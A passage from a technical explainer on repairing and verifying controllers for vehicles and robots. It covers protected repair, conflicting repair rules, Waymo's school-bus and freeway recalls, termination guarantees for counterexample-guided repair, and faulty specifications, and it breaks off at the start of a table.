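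4. It keeps a change only if every sampled run from a protected region still succeeds. Once a region has no failed runs left, it becomes protected too.
5. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

To choose between changes, the algorithm maximises

average robustness in the region under repair + λ × average of log(robustness) over the protected samples,

where λ sets how much weight protection gets. The logarithm makes the score fall steeply as a protected run approaches failure. A drop in robustness from 2 to 1 lowers the logarithm by 0.7, whereas a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by 2.3. The search therefore tends to avoid changes that leave a protected run with almost no margin, and step 4 rejects any that make one fail.

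Lu and colleagues compared this with the same search without protection. They used two test systems, the mountain car and an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds.

| | Underwater vehicle, protected | Underwater vehicle, unprotected | Mountain car, protected | Mountain car, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing regions repaired | 730 of 896 | 730 of 896 | 123 of 523 | 189 of 523 |
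| Proved regions that lost their proof | 0 of 141 | 9 of 141 | 0 of 366 | 29 of 366 |
| Regions with a proof afterwards | 173 | 132 | 469 | 485 |
| Regions with failed runs afterwards | 166 | 166 | 410 | 363 |

Protection had no downside on the underwater vehicle. On the mountain car, it prevented losses but left more failing regions overall than the unprotected repair did. An operator who starts the car only from proved regions will want protection, but one who starts it anywhere might prefer the unprotected repair.

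The counts also show that a region can lose its proof without any of its runs failing. On the underwater vehicle, the 166 regions with failed runs after the unprotected repair are exactly those it did not fix (896 − 730). The nine regions that lost their proof therefore had no failed runs and may still work.

On the mountain car, even the protected repair seems to have caused damage. It fixed 123 of 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 had failed runs afterwards. The algorithm did not protect the 11 regions that had passed all their sampled runs without a proof, and the extra ten must have come from these, because none came from the proved regions.

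The underwater results suggest that repairs can carry over to similar situations. The algorithm ran its main loop only seven times and targeted one region each time, so at least 723 of the 730 repaired regions improved without being targeted. However, the number of proved regions rose by only 32, so the evidence for most of the repairs comes from sampled runs.

Proofs take so much computation that the search itself relies on samples. On the mountain car, the verifier needed 33 minutes per region on average, or about 490 hours for all 900 regions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) instead adds a small patch to a controller where a verifier finds that its actions need correcting. A later section covers proofs that a patch leaves the rest of a controller's behaviour unchanged.

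### When two correct repairs conflict

Rules that accumulate from separate failures can each be right for their own case and still clash. Take an invented example of a car travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second), with two rules from earlier repairs:

- The lorry rule dates from a crash into a stationary lorry. If an obstacle is less than 30 metres ahead, the car must brake at 6 metres per second squared or more.
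- The van rule dates from a drive in which the car braked hard for a distant traffic light and a van hit it from behind. If a vehicle is less than 10 metres behind, the car must brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared.

Now a lorry is standing 25 metres ahead and a van is following 8 metres behind. No braking level satisfies both rules. If the van rule takes priority, the car hits the lorry at √(15² − 2 × 2 × 25) ≈ 11.2 metres per second, or 40 km/h. If the lorry rule takes priority, the car can stop within 19 metres, but if the van's driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the van hits the car at a relative speed of about 22 km/h.

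Giving the lorry rule priority is better here. But if the obstacle is an empty cardboard box, the van rule should take priority, so a fixed order is wrong in one of the two cases. µDrive lets the rule that starts first block the other, which is no better, because the order in which the rules trigger doesn't depend on which danger is greater.

A better repair revises the lorry rule to account for the van behind the car. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 56 metres to stop. If it starts braking at that rate 60 metres from the lorry, it can avoid the lorry without braking hard in front of the van. This works only if the car detects the lorry that early.

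Replaying both old scenarios with both rules loaded would not expose the conflict, because the lorry scenario has no van and the van scenario has no obstacle. A constraint solver could search for such conflicts by checking whether two rules can apply at the same time and require incompatible actions. For FixDrive's 22 programs, that means checking 231 pairs. The solver would still miss indirect conflicts, such as when one rule slows the car and so creates a situation that another rule handles badly.

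### Re-running the old scenarios

Replaying every earlier scenario after each repair is still worthwhile, because it catches new rules that undo old repairs. Software engineers call this regression testing. RoboBugBench's criteria for surviving behaviour serve the same purpose for a single defect.

The work grows with the number of repairs. An engineer with 100 old scenarios who runs each one 20 times needs 2,000 runs to check the next repair. At 90 seconds per run, that takes 50 hours on one simulator, or 5 hours on ten.

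Some of these runs will fail by chance. If each old scenario still fails in 1% of runs, about 20 of the 2,000 runs will fail even if the new repair has damaged nothing. The engineer therefore has to compare failure rates before and after the repair instead of expecting no failures.

A collection built from past failures also leaves out situations the system has always handled well. If a car has never had trouble with roundabouts, no violation record contains one, and a repair that ruins how it drives through them will still pass. The collection also needs ordinary drives, checked against all the traffic rules and not only for collisions.

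### A recall over stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has documented a conflict between two reasonable requirements for its cars on public roads. The cars must stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but they must also keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on because their software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for keeping out of the way already existed, but a software release in August 2025 caused this regression by changing how the cars predict what other road users will do.

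NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car with no safety operator on board stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side, close to students getting off.

Waymo changed the order of priority so that keeping out of the way no longer outranks staying stopped. It installed the new software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the behaviour. In the filing, it mentions "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe the tests.

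Reports of violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo told it about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Government Technology reported that the district concluded the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But Waymo was still installing the software until 17 November, so the cars in those five incidents may not have had it.

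An incident on 12 January 2026 happened after the rollout. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

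Replaying the September failures would probably not have revealed this problem. The January incident broke the same rule, but a person's wrong answer contributed to it, and Waymo's account of the original fault mentions no such error. The incident therefore shows that the cars could still break the rule in another way, but it does not show that the change of priority failed.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents, and opening the inquiry is not a finding that the remedy failed.

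The monthly rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them came after the fix. With invented numbers, 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the ten months after it would be a fall from 5 a month to 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the actual rates are not public, because the total is hidden in the regulator's filing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Citations are an incomplete measure, because not every incident leads to one.

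### Repeated repairs for closed freeway lanes

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also submitted by Waymo, the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

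New software corrected the priorities, improved recognition and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. All of Waymo's driverless cars had it by 29 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

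The incidents show that the June software did not prevent every violation of this kind, but they do not establish whether the original fault remained, the update caused a new one, or the cars encountered situations that neither repair had covered. Waymo issued another recall in November, for 4,488 cars, and is still working on a permanent fix. Until that is ready, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which prevents these violations but also prevents all the freeway trips the cars would have completed safely.

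## When can the loop be proved to end with a safe system?

A proof that a repair loop works has to show that the loop stops and that the final program is safe. FixDrive guarantees neither, because it may never produce a suggestion that passes, and a pass covers only one scenario. Researchers have proved one or both properties for simpler systems.

### Ruling out failed programs

The loop must stop if there are finitely many candidate programs and it never tries a failed one twice. Suppose a repair can set only six of µDrive's parameters, and each has ten permitted values. There are then a million possible programs, so after at most that many tests the loop has either found one that passes or shown that none does.

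When a language model samples each repair independently, a failed attempt doesn't eliminate any candidates. In FixDrive's stuck-car scenario, the chance that every suggestion so far has failed shrinks with each attempt but never reaches zero. If no µDrive program could solve the problem, the loop would run forever, because no number of failures proves that the next suggestion will fail too. The loop needs to reject repeats and also have a fallback that tries the remaining candidates in order, because the model may keep suggesting programs that have already failed. If the simulator's runs vary, ruling out a program after one failed replay may discard a good repair that failed by chance.

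A finite set of candidates can still be too large to check one by one. The mountain car's controller table had about 10³²⁸ possible versions. One counterexample can rule out many programs at once, but Jha and Seshia show that this help has limits. If the candidates are a correct braking program and a thousand variants, each wrong at a different distance from the obstacle, a counterexample at 37 metres rules out only the variant that is wrong there, so the loop may need a thousand counterexamples. Jha and Seshia also prove that finding the right program with the fewest possible questions is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe the task has no efficient general solution.

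### Counterexamples that cover a whole path

The program-synthesis loop of Solar-Lezama and colleagues was guaranteed to end because it could collect only finitely many inputs. *Path-Based Program Repair* (Riener, Ehlers and Fey, 2015) gets a similar guarantee by grouping inputs by the path they take through the code. The method requires as input which assignments are faulty and what must be true before and after the program runs.

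As an invented example, take a program that should set m to the larger of a and b:

- If a > b, it sets m to a.
- Otherwise, it also sets m to a, which is wrong.

A counterexample such as a = 2, b = 5 identifies the second path. The method then works out what the faulty line must do for every input that follows that path. Whenever a ≤ b, m must equal one of the two numbers and be at least as large as both. A synthesis tool finds that m = b meets both conditions, which fixes the program for infinitely many inputs in one round.

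If the program has finitely many paths, the repair loop ends, and it finds a repair if and only if one exists at the suspected location. This assumes that the tools for finding counterexamples and synthesising code always terminate. The guarantee doesn't cover a controller that runs in an endless loop, because it can have infinitely many paths.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) deals with programs that exchange messages and can have infinitely many states. In one example, a program reads a password of at least four digits and sends it to a second program, which encrypts it by doubling it. A password of 2⁶³ becomes 2⁶⁴, which is too large to store. The repair adds a check that the password is below 2⁶³.

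Frenkel and colleagues guarantee that their method ends if the original program already satisfies the specification. If it does not, they guarantee only that each round removes a bad behaviour. A program can have infinitely many bad behaviours, and they describe cases in which removing them one at a time never finishes. Most of their test cases, however, took two to five rounds.

### When a neural network has infinitely many inputs

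Boetius and colleagues study when their loop must end, even though a network's parameters and inputs can both take infinitely many values. The loop looks for parameters that work on a growing list of counterexamples. In the table, the worst counterexample is the input that violates the specification by the largest amount.

| What the loop repairs | Permitted inputs | Counterexample used | Must the loop end? |
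|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | Box | Worst, taken at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Open in 2023 |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
| Any model, even a linear one | Even a bounded interval | Arbitrary | No |

The first two results hold because, when the output is linear in the inputs, the worst violation always occurs at a corner of the permitted region. Two inputs that each have a minimum and a maximum give four corners. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, all later parameters have to meet the specification there. If the worst input is a corner already on the list, no input violates the specification, so the loop collects at most four counterexamples. For n inputs the limit is 2ⁿ.

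Some linear models can be repaired without the loop. Boetius and colleagues repaired models that predict the position of a number in a sorted list by imposing the error limit at both ends of every relevant interval in a single calculation. With this method, 72% of the models met the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58% and 30% with two repair loops. Where it failed, no linear model could have met the limit with the small safety margin they required, because the calculation is exact.

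Unbounded inputs can send the loop away from the solution. One of Boetius and colleagues' examples has a single parameter θ and requires, for every real number x,

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1.

The objective to minimise is max(0, −θ), which is zero for every θ ≥ 0. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0. The input x = 0 is a worst counterexample, and θ = 1 removes it. Then x = 1 is a worst counterexample, and θ = 2 removes that. The loop can continue like this forever, although θ = −1 satisfies the requirement for every x. It never reaches θ = −1 because a large enough positive θ always removes the counterexamples collected so far while keeping the objective at zero.

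When inputs are bounded, the counterexamples cannot grow without limit. But in a neural network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the permitted region and can move whenever the parameters change, so the argument about corners also fails. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends in this case. In November 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* still cited their work to explain why repair by retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed to end.

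### Does the choice of counterexample matter?

In theory, the choice can determine whether the loop ends. Boetius and colleagues' example again has one parameter, θ, which must be as close to zero as possible while satisfying θ − x ≥ 0 for all x from 0 to 1. The answer is θ = 1.

The loop starts at θ = 0. Suppose the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, and the counterexample in round N happens to be ½ − 1/(N + 2).

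| Round | Counterexample x | New θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

θ approaches ½ but never gets there, so every x from ½ to 1 still violates the requirement however long the loop runs. Each round rules out infinitely many values of θ, yet infinitely many unsuitable ones always remain. Ruling out failures is therefore enough only when the number of candidates is finite. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, produces θ = 1 in the first round, and the loop is finished.

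A small safety margin also solves the problem here. If the repair step must satisfy θ − x ≥ 0.0001 at each counterexample, θ rises by more than 0.0001 per round and reaches 1 within 10,000 rounds.

The same reasoning extends to a neural network with bounded inputs if f, the score that is negative when the network breaks the rule, never changes by more than a fixed amount L per unit of input. If f is at least ε at an old counterexample, it cannot be negative within a distance of ε/L. Each new counterexample must therefore be farther than ε/L from all the old ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. The loop must end if every repair step succeeds and the same L holds for all the repaired networks. But with five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.0001, there is room for about 10²⁵ points, so the guarantee has little practical value.

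In practice, arbitrary counterexamples usually suffice. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on avoiding collisions. The loop repaired all of them within the three-hour limit when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, and about 82% when it used worst counterexamples. On 50 repairs of an image classifier, it succeeded in 100% with arbitrary counterexamples and 96% with worst ones. Success rates were equal on two sets of smaller networks.

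Using the worst counterexamples usually reduced the number of rounds on the larger networks, but finding them took so long that the whole repair was often slower. The failed repairs ran out of time or got stuck trying to remove the counterexamples they had, and none showed signs of an endless loop. For the image classifier, the quickest approach in 70% of cases was to start with a fast falsifier and use the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. These experiments used a safety margin of 0.0001, which may be one reason the loop did not stall as it did in the θ example.

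Jha and Seshia prove that a learner gains nothing from always receiving the smallest counterexample, which seems to contradict the previous example. Their proof covers learners that receive correct behaviours as well as counterexamples and choose from an infinite set of programs. The possible behaviours are numbered from 0, and the smallest counterexample is the one with the lowest number. If a learner receives number 50, it can ask the verifier about numbers 0 to 49 one at a time and find the smallest itself.

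The learner in the θ example can't rely on a finite search, because infinitely many real numbers lie between 1/6 and 1, whereas only finitely many whole numbers lie below 50. It also follows a fixed repair rule, while Jha and Seshia's learner can query programs other than those it proposes to use.

If the verifier reports only counterexamples below a fixed size, there are sets of programs that no learner can tell apart. A simulator that stops every run after 60 seconds has the same weakness, because a program that always fails in the 61st second looks identical to a safe one.

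Another type of verifier reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct behaviour seen so far, much as engineers may simulate a system only for as long as its longest known good run. This limit reduces what a learner with unlimited memory can learn. For a learner with limited memory, it rules out some sets of programs but makes others learnable. Those others become learnable because the verifier's answers depend on earlier correct behaviours, so the learner can use the answers to reconstruct examples it no longer stores.

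Jha and Seshia count a learner as successful if it eventually settles on the right program, even if it gets no signal that it has done so. This criterion is too weak for repairing a vehicle, because an engineer has to know when the repair is finished.

### How ReachECO repairs a controller

ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, combines a finite set of candidates with a verifier that covers every run from a region of starting states. It repairs a type of neural controller that can be converted exactly into a digital circuit. This type of controller divides the possible states into a grid of cells and applies one action throughout each cell, as the table in the mountain car repair does.

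ReachECO works as follows:

1. It starts with boxes that contain all the starting states and computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach by the next control step. It also computes the states in between, so a brief collision between two steps does not escape the check.
2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a safer action there. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the start.
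3. Each successful search produces a constraint that records the safe options. A solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold, and tries to stay close to the original controller.
4. ReachECO adds a patch that changes the action only in the chosen cells. It then repeats the forward computation from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The boxes over-approximate the reachable states, so they include every state the system can reach and may include some that it cannot. ReachECO merges boxes that fall in the same cell to limit their number. If a merged box fails, ReachECO recomputes that part without merging, in case the merger caused the apparent failure.

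The loop succeeds if the boxes stay clear of the unsafe states for a chosen number of steps, T. It can also succeed earlier if all the boxes for the next step lie inside those for the current step. The system can then never reach any new states, so it stays safe forever.

The paper's cruise-control benchmark shows why the search has to go backwards. The controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, and the car can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared. If the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 40 metres per second and the controller lets it coast from a gap of 9 metres, the gap shrinks to 5 metres, then to 1 metre, and the car crashes in the next step.

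| Gap when full braking starts | Gap after each further 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 m | Crash during the first step |
| 5 m | 1.5 m, then a crash |
| 9 m | 5.5 m, 3 m, 1.5 m, then 1 m with the closing speed at zero |

ReachECO requires safety up to the moment of the original crash and finds that the controller has to brake at 9 metres. A search that considers only one step would judge braking at 5 metres safe. ReachECO checks whole boxes of states, and the action has to work for every box that could follow.

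During the search, ReachECO can also record regions from which no available action prevents a crash, such as the state at 1 metre, so that it doesn't search them again. On a smaller version of the benchmark, with gaps of up to 30 metres, this cut the average repair time from 163 seconds to 29. When ReachECO was given the exact point of no return, the repair took 3 seconds.

Separate searches can also produce conflicting constraints. In an invented example, a car has to steer left from one position and right from another position in the same cell. Since the cell can have only one action, ReachECO searches earlier steps for a way to keep one of the two runs out of that cell.

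### What the theorems guarantee

The paper proves three theorems about ReachECO.

| Property | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe for T steps, or forever if the boxes stop producing new states | The boxes cover every state the real system can reach, and ReachECO rechecks every step that a repair could affect |
| Termination | ReachECO returns either such a controller or the answer "unknown" | There are finitely many cells, actions, starting boxes and steps, and the solver finds a joint solution whenever one exists |
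| Completeness | If some controller on the same grid passes the verifier's checks for T steps, ReachECO returns a safe one | The termination assumptions hold, and the search tries every action |

The termination proof builds on the finite-candidate argument that each new constraint rules out the controller that just failed, and a finite grid with finitely many actions allows only finitely many controllers. However, ReachECO sometimes drops an old constraint to resolve a conflict, which could make a controller that the constraint had ruled out available again. It drops a constraint only when replacing it with one that reaches back to the starting states, and it never drops one of those, so such replacements can happen only finitely many times.

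The loop can terminate without a repair, because it can end with the answer "unknown". That answer doesn't prove that the controller cannot be repaired. A safe controller may exist that the verifier cannot prove safe, because the verifier's boxes include dangerous states that the real system never reaches. In that case, the loop might succeed with a finer grid or tighter boxes.

Completeness also requires a search that is rarely practical. With 11 possible actions, there are 11³ = 1,331 sequences of three actions, but about 285 billion sequences of eleven. On the full cruise-control benchmark, some searches had to cover at least eleven steps, so ReachECO tried only full braking. Under a weaker version of the theorem, ReachECO still finds a repair if the limited search includes the actions of at least one controller that passes the checks. Full braking is an obvious choice when the only danger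 is hitting the vehicle in front, but a car between two obstacles may have no such obvious action.

### Cruise control and the comparison with retraining

The cruise-control tests used five trained controllers and gaps of up to 100 metres. Before repair, each controller crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 sampled runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved that they would never crash from the chosen starting states, which covered about 96% of those from which a crash was avoidable. The controllers' average reward, which also favours gentle driving, rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

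| Method | Knew the point of no return? | Time | States with a changed action | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining the same type of controller on counterexamples | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining a conventional neural network on counterexamples | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
| Local patch for a conventional network | Yes | 88 s, repair only | 1% | No, the verifier did not support it |
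| ReachECO, full braking only | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| STL-Gym | No | 47 s, repair only | 41% | No |

STL-Gym, a method from 2022, retrains a controller by reinforcement learning, with robustness as the reward. Here the rule was that the gap must always stay above zero, and the reward at each step was the smallest gap so far. The researchers did five runs of 200,000 training steps and tested the controller at ten stages of each. At every stage, it crashed in at least some tests that started close to the point of no return. In some runs, its general performance also got much worse.

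ReachECO's constraints enforce safe behaviour in every state, while a reward for robustness only makes it more likely. The comparison of times and changes is less fair, because STL-Gym started from a different type of network and ReachECO had the hint to try full braking.

The local patch changed the fewest states, partly because its network was safer to begin with. It shows that a small, targeted change is sometimes possible even when no available verifier can confirm the result.

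### Docking a spacecraft and steering between obstacles

In the second benchmark, a spacecraft has to approach a docking point without exceeding a speed limit that falls from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres away to 0.2 at the docking point. The forward computation needed more than 850 one-second steps for every box to reach the goal. In a 2025 competition, no tool had fully verified even a smaller set of starting states.

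ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each:

- The first was safe in every sampled run, but ReachECO had to change 5 cells before it could prove this.
- The second needed no changes.
- The third was safe in only 76% of sampled runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its nearly 700 million cells.

The second controller's certificate covers only the starting region that ReachECO checked. In separate tests from a circle 130 metres from the docking point, the controller broke the speed limit in about 4% of runs. Part of that circle lies outside the checked region, so the certificate is correct even though the controller can fail.

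The third shows that a small change in behaviour can require a large patch. The circuit has to recognise each of the 3,309 cells, and the patch uses almost as many logic elements as the original controller. It adds no delay because it runs in parallel with the controller.

In the third benchmark, a car has to steer past two rectangular obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the formula for passing replays still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The verifier found a possible safety violation after three steps and could not certify the controller.

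ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, about 0.1% of the grid. It needed 1,358 searches that looked one step ahead, 88 that looked two steps ahead and 7 that looked three. The sampled runs almost never entered some of the repaired regions. The experiment doesn't show whether the original controller had rare failures there or the boxes included collisions that could not happen. Either way, the repaired controller has a proof that covers every run from the starting region, which the 1,000 successful runs could not provide.

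### What the proof leaves out

ReachECO's guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. In the cruise-control model, the car can slow down relative to the vehicle ahead at 100 metres per second squared, more than ten times as fast as an ordinary car can. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the modelled car needs 20² / (2 × 100) = 2 metres to avoid a crash, while a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. A controller proved safe in the model could therefore crash on a real road.

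The model also assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, so the proof does not cover cases where that vehicle brakes. Engineers could include a range of braking forces and movements by the other driver in the computation, but this would make the boxes larger and the verifier more likely to reject a safe controller.

The proof also assumes that the controller receives the exact gap and closing speed, whereas a real car has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. An error of a metre could make the controller assign the car to the wrong cell and select the wrong action. The proof further assumes that the specification is correct, since ReachECO uses whatever set of unsafe states the engineer supplies.

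The number of variables is the main obstacle to using the method on a complete driving system. The cruise-control model has two variables, and the docking and steering models have four each. The steering controller divides two of its variables into 20 intervals and two into 10, which makes 40,000 cells. Ten variables with 20 intervals each would make about 10 trillion cells. On a real road, every nearby vehicle adds at least a position and a speed, and a camera image has millions of values. The paper names higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge for future work.

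Today, it might be more realistic to repair a small controller inside a larger system, such as one that controls braking from an estimated gap and closing speed. The proof would cover the braking decision for every combination of gap and closing speed in the chosen range. It would not cover the modules that produce those estimates, and it would hold for the whole car only if no other module could override the brakes.

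## What if the specification is at fault?

Engineers can get the specification wrong as well as the program. A specification may permit bad behaviour, forbid acceptable behaviour, or require something that no controller could do. The first error is the hardest to notice, because the check passes.

### Rules that a parked car satisfies

A parked car never breaks a speed limit, and it also satisfies FixDrive's "no collision" rule as long as nobody drives into it. Sun and colleagues write that rule, and the "finish the journey" rule that catches the parked car, as follows:

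no collision = always not (another object within 0.1 metres)

finish the journey = always ((eventually, within 200 time units, speed > 0.5) or close to the destination)

If the nearest object to a parked car is always 5 metres away, the car's robustness on "no collision" is 4.9. FixDrive's repaired cars, which drove through the two junctions where Apollo had crashed, scored 1.37 and 4.41. A search that maximised robustness on this rule alone would therefore select the parked car.

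The parked car scores −0.5 on "finish the journey" unless it is already close to its destination. Apollo scored almost as low, −0.42, in the scenario where it got stuck.

The two rules together still permit a car to drive around the same block forever, because "finish the journey" requires movement but not arrival. A deadline for reaching the destination would close that gap. Watching some of the runs that pass may reveal other gaps that nobody has thought of.

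### Supervisors that satisfy their formula by giving up

A more complicated formula can have a similar gap that is much harder to spot. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, study supervisors, the programs that decide which of a robot's abilities to use next and what to do when one fails. A synthesis tool builds the supervisor automatically from a formula of the form

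assumptions about the environment ⇒ guarantees about the supervisor.

The formula is "realizable" if some supervisor satisfies it whatever the environment does, and in that case the tool produces such a supervisor. But the formula is an implication, which is also true when its left side is false, so a supervisor can satisfy it by making an assumption fail.

This happened with a simulated robot that had to bring butter and bread to a dining table. No supervisor can guarantee delivery if every movement fails, so one version of the formula included the assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A flag marked a move as outstanding from the first attempt until one succeeded. The exact assumption was that, infinitely often, either no move is outstanding or a move succeeds.

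The resulting supervisor could enter a loop in which it kept trying to put an item down and never tried to move the robot again. Without another attempt, no move could succeed, so the flag stayed set forever. This made the assumption false, so the formula no longer required delivery and the supervisor could satisfy it without finishing the task.

Conner and colleagues recommend a formula without this assumption. It requires that the supervisor repeatedly either reaches the goal or has an action fail. Of the versions they tested, only this formula without the flags produced usable supervisors in all six comparisons and with both ways of encoding the robot's actions. It guarantees delivery only if the failures eventually stop, so a robot with a broken gripper could satisfy it by retrying forever.

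They also check each supervisor after synthesis. Their auditor treats the supervisor as a graph and looks for reachable cycles from which no path leads to the goal. If it finds one, the supervisor is not deployed on the robot. The auditor does not flag a cycle with a path to the goal, even if the robot might never take that path. The result also depends on how the goal is defined. For a quadcopter, the goal was "finished or failed", so passing the audit showed that the flight could end, but not that the mission could succeed.

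### Requirements that forbid acceptable behaviour

Suppose a manufacturer fits a new engine that can safely run faster than the old one. When it does, it violates the old speed limit even though nothing is wrong. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that repairs the requirement instead of the system. The tool handles requirements for models in Simulink, a widely used program for designing control systems. Each requirement has the form "if this precondition holds, then this postcondition must hold".

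The tool takes the faulty requirement and a set of recorded runs, and searches for a requirement that every run satisfies. In one example, the requirement limits the engine to 4,650 revolutions per minute whenever the throttle and brake are within their normal ranges, but the engine reaches 4,765 in a recorded run. Raising the limit to 4,800 would repair the requirement, as would narrowing the precondition so that the limit stops applying once the throttle has been almost fully open for 2.56 seconds.

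A limit of 46,500 would also fit the run, but it would be useless as a requirement. To avoid such results, the search scores each candidate on three qualities besides correctness:

- **Meaning.** A solver checks whether the requirement is true whatever the data. The score also penalises comparisons between different units, such as engine speed and throttle percentage.
- **Similarity.** The score counts how many edits separate the candidate from the original.
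- **Informativeness.** The candidate loses points if its precondition never holds, if both halves hold at every moment of every run, or if its limits are far from anything the system did.

The search starts with the original requirement and nine random ones. Over ten generations, it recombines and mutates them, keeping those with the best trade-offs between the scores.

Babikian and colleagues tested the tool on 12 requirements for six models, with 100 runs per model. The most productive version returned 972 candidates. Of these, 557 fitted all the runs, and 267 of those also passed the checks on meaning. An expert then reviewed the top ten candidates for each model and found 47 of the 60 useful when the ranking put informativeness first, and 38 when it put similarity first.

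The standard for "useful" was low, because the expert rejected only requirements that were always true or that restricted a variable to a single value. One original requirement was that the engine stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for the first 10 seconds. A repair that counted as useful replaced the time limit with a limit on braking, so the requirement no longer applied when the driver braked harder than that limit. The repaired requirement fits the runs but has no obvious engineering reason behind it.

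A more serious problem is that, for two of the six models, the tool rewrote the requirements to fit behaviour known to be wrong. These models originally had no failures, so the researchers used versions with faults added deliberately. The expert rated 19 of the top 20 repairs for these models useful (with informativeness ranked first).

The runs cannot show whether the requirement or the system is at fault. Babikian and colleagues assume that engineers have already decided which is at fault, for example by checking the development history. If someone deliberately replaced a component, the requirement may be out of date.

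### A deadline that no controller can meet

*A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives an example of an impossible requirement. A robot must enter a region within 2 seconds and then stay there for 8 seconds. To get there, it has to travel at least 5 metres east and 7 metres north. In each direction, it starts at 1 metre per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and has a top speed of 2 metres per second.

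The northward distance decides the matter. The robot covers at most 1.5 metres in the first second, while it accelerates, and 2 metres in every second after that. After 2 seconds it has covered at most 3.5 of the 7 metres, so no controller can meet the deadline. The shortest possible time T satisfies

1.5 + 2(T − 1) = 7, so T = 3.75 seconds.

Lengthening the deadline by 1.75 seconds is therefore just enough. The region has no far edge, so the robot can stay inside for the required 8 seconds even though it arrives at full speed.

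Few tasks are simple enough to solve by hand. The standard method divides time into steps and has a solver look for commands that satisfy the formula at every step. If there are none, it identifies a set of conflicting constraints and relaxes them. Malik's own method avoids time steps by converting each time limit into a distance. It assumes that a controller can close a gap of r metres in

r^0.8 / 0.48 seconds.

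By this formula, the robot covers only 0.95 metres in the 2 seconds before the deadline. The method also adds a safety buffer of 5.38 metres so the robot cannot drift out of the region during the 8 seconds. The total shortfall is 7 + 5.38 − 0.95 ≈ 11.43 metres, which the formula converts into 14.6 extra seconds.

| Method | Latest permitted arrival | Required stay | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
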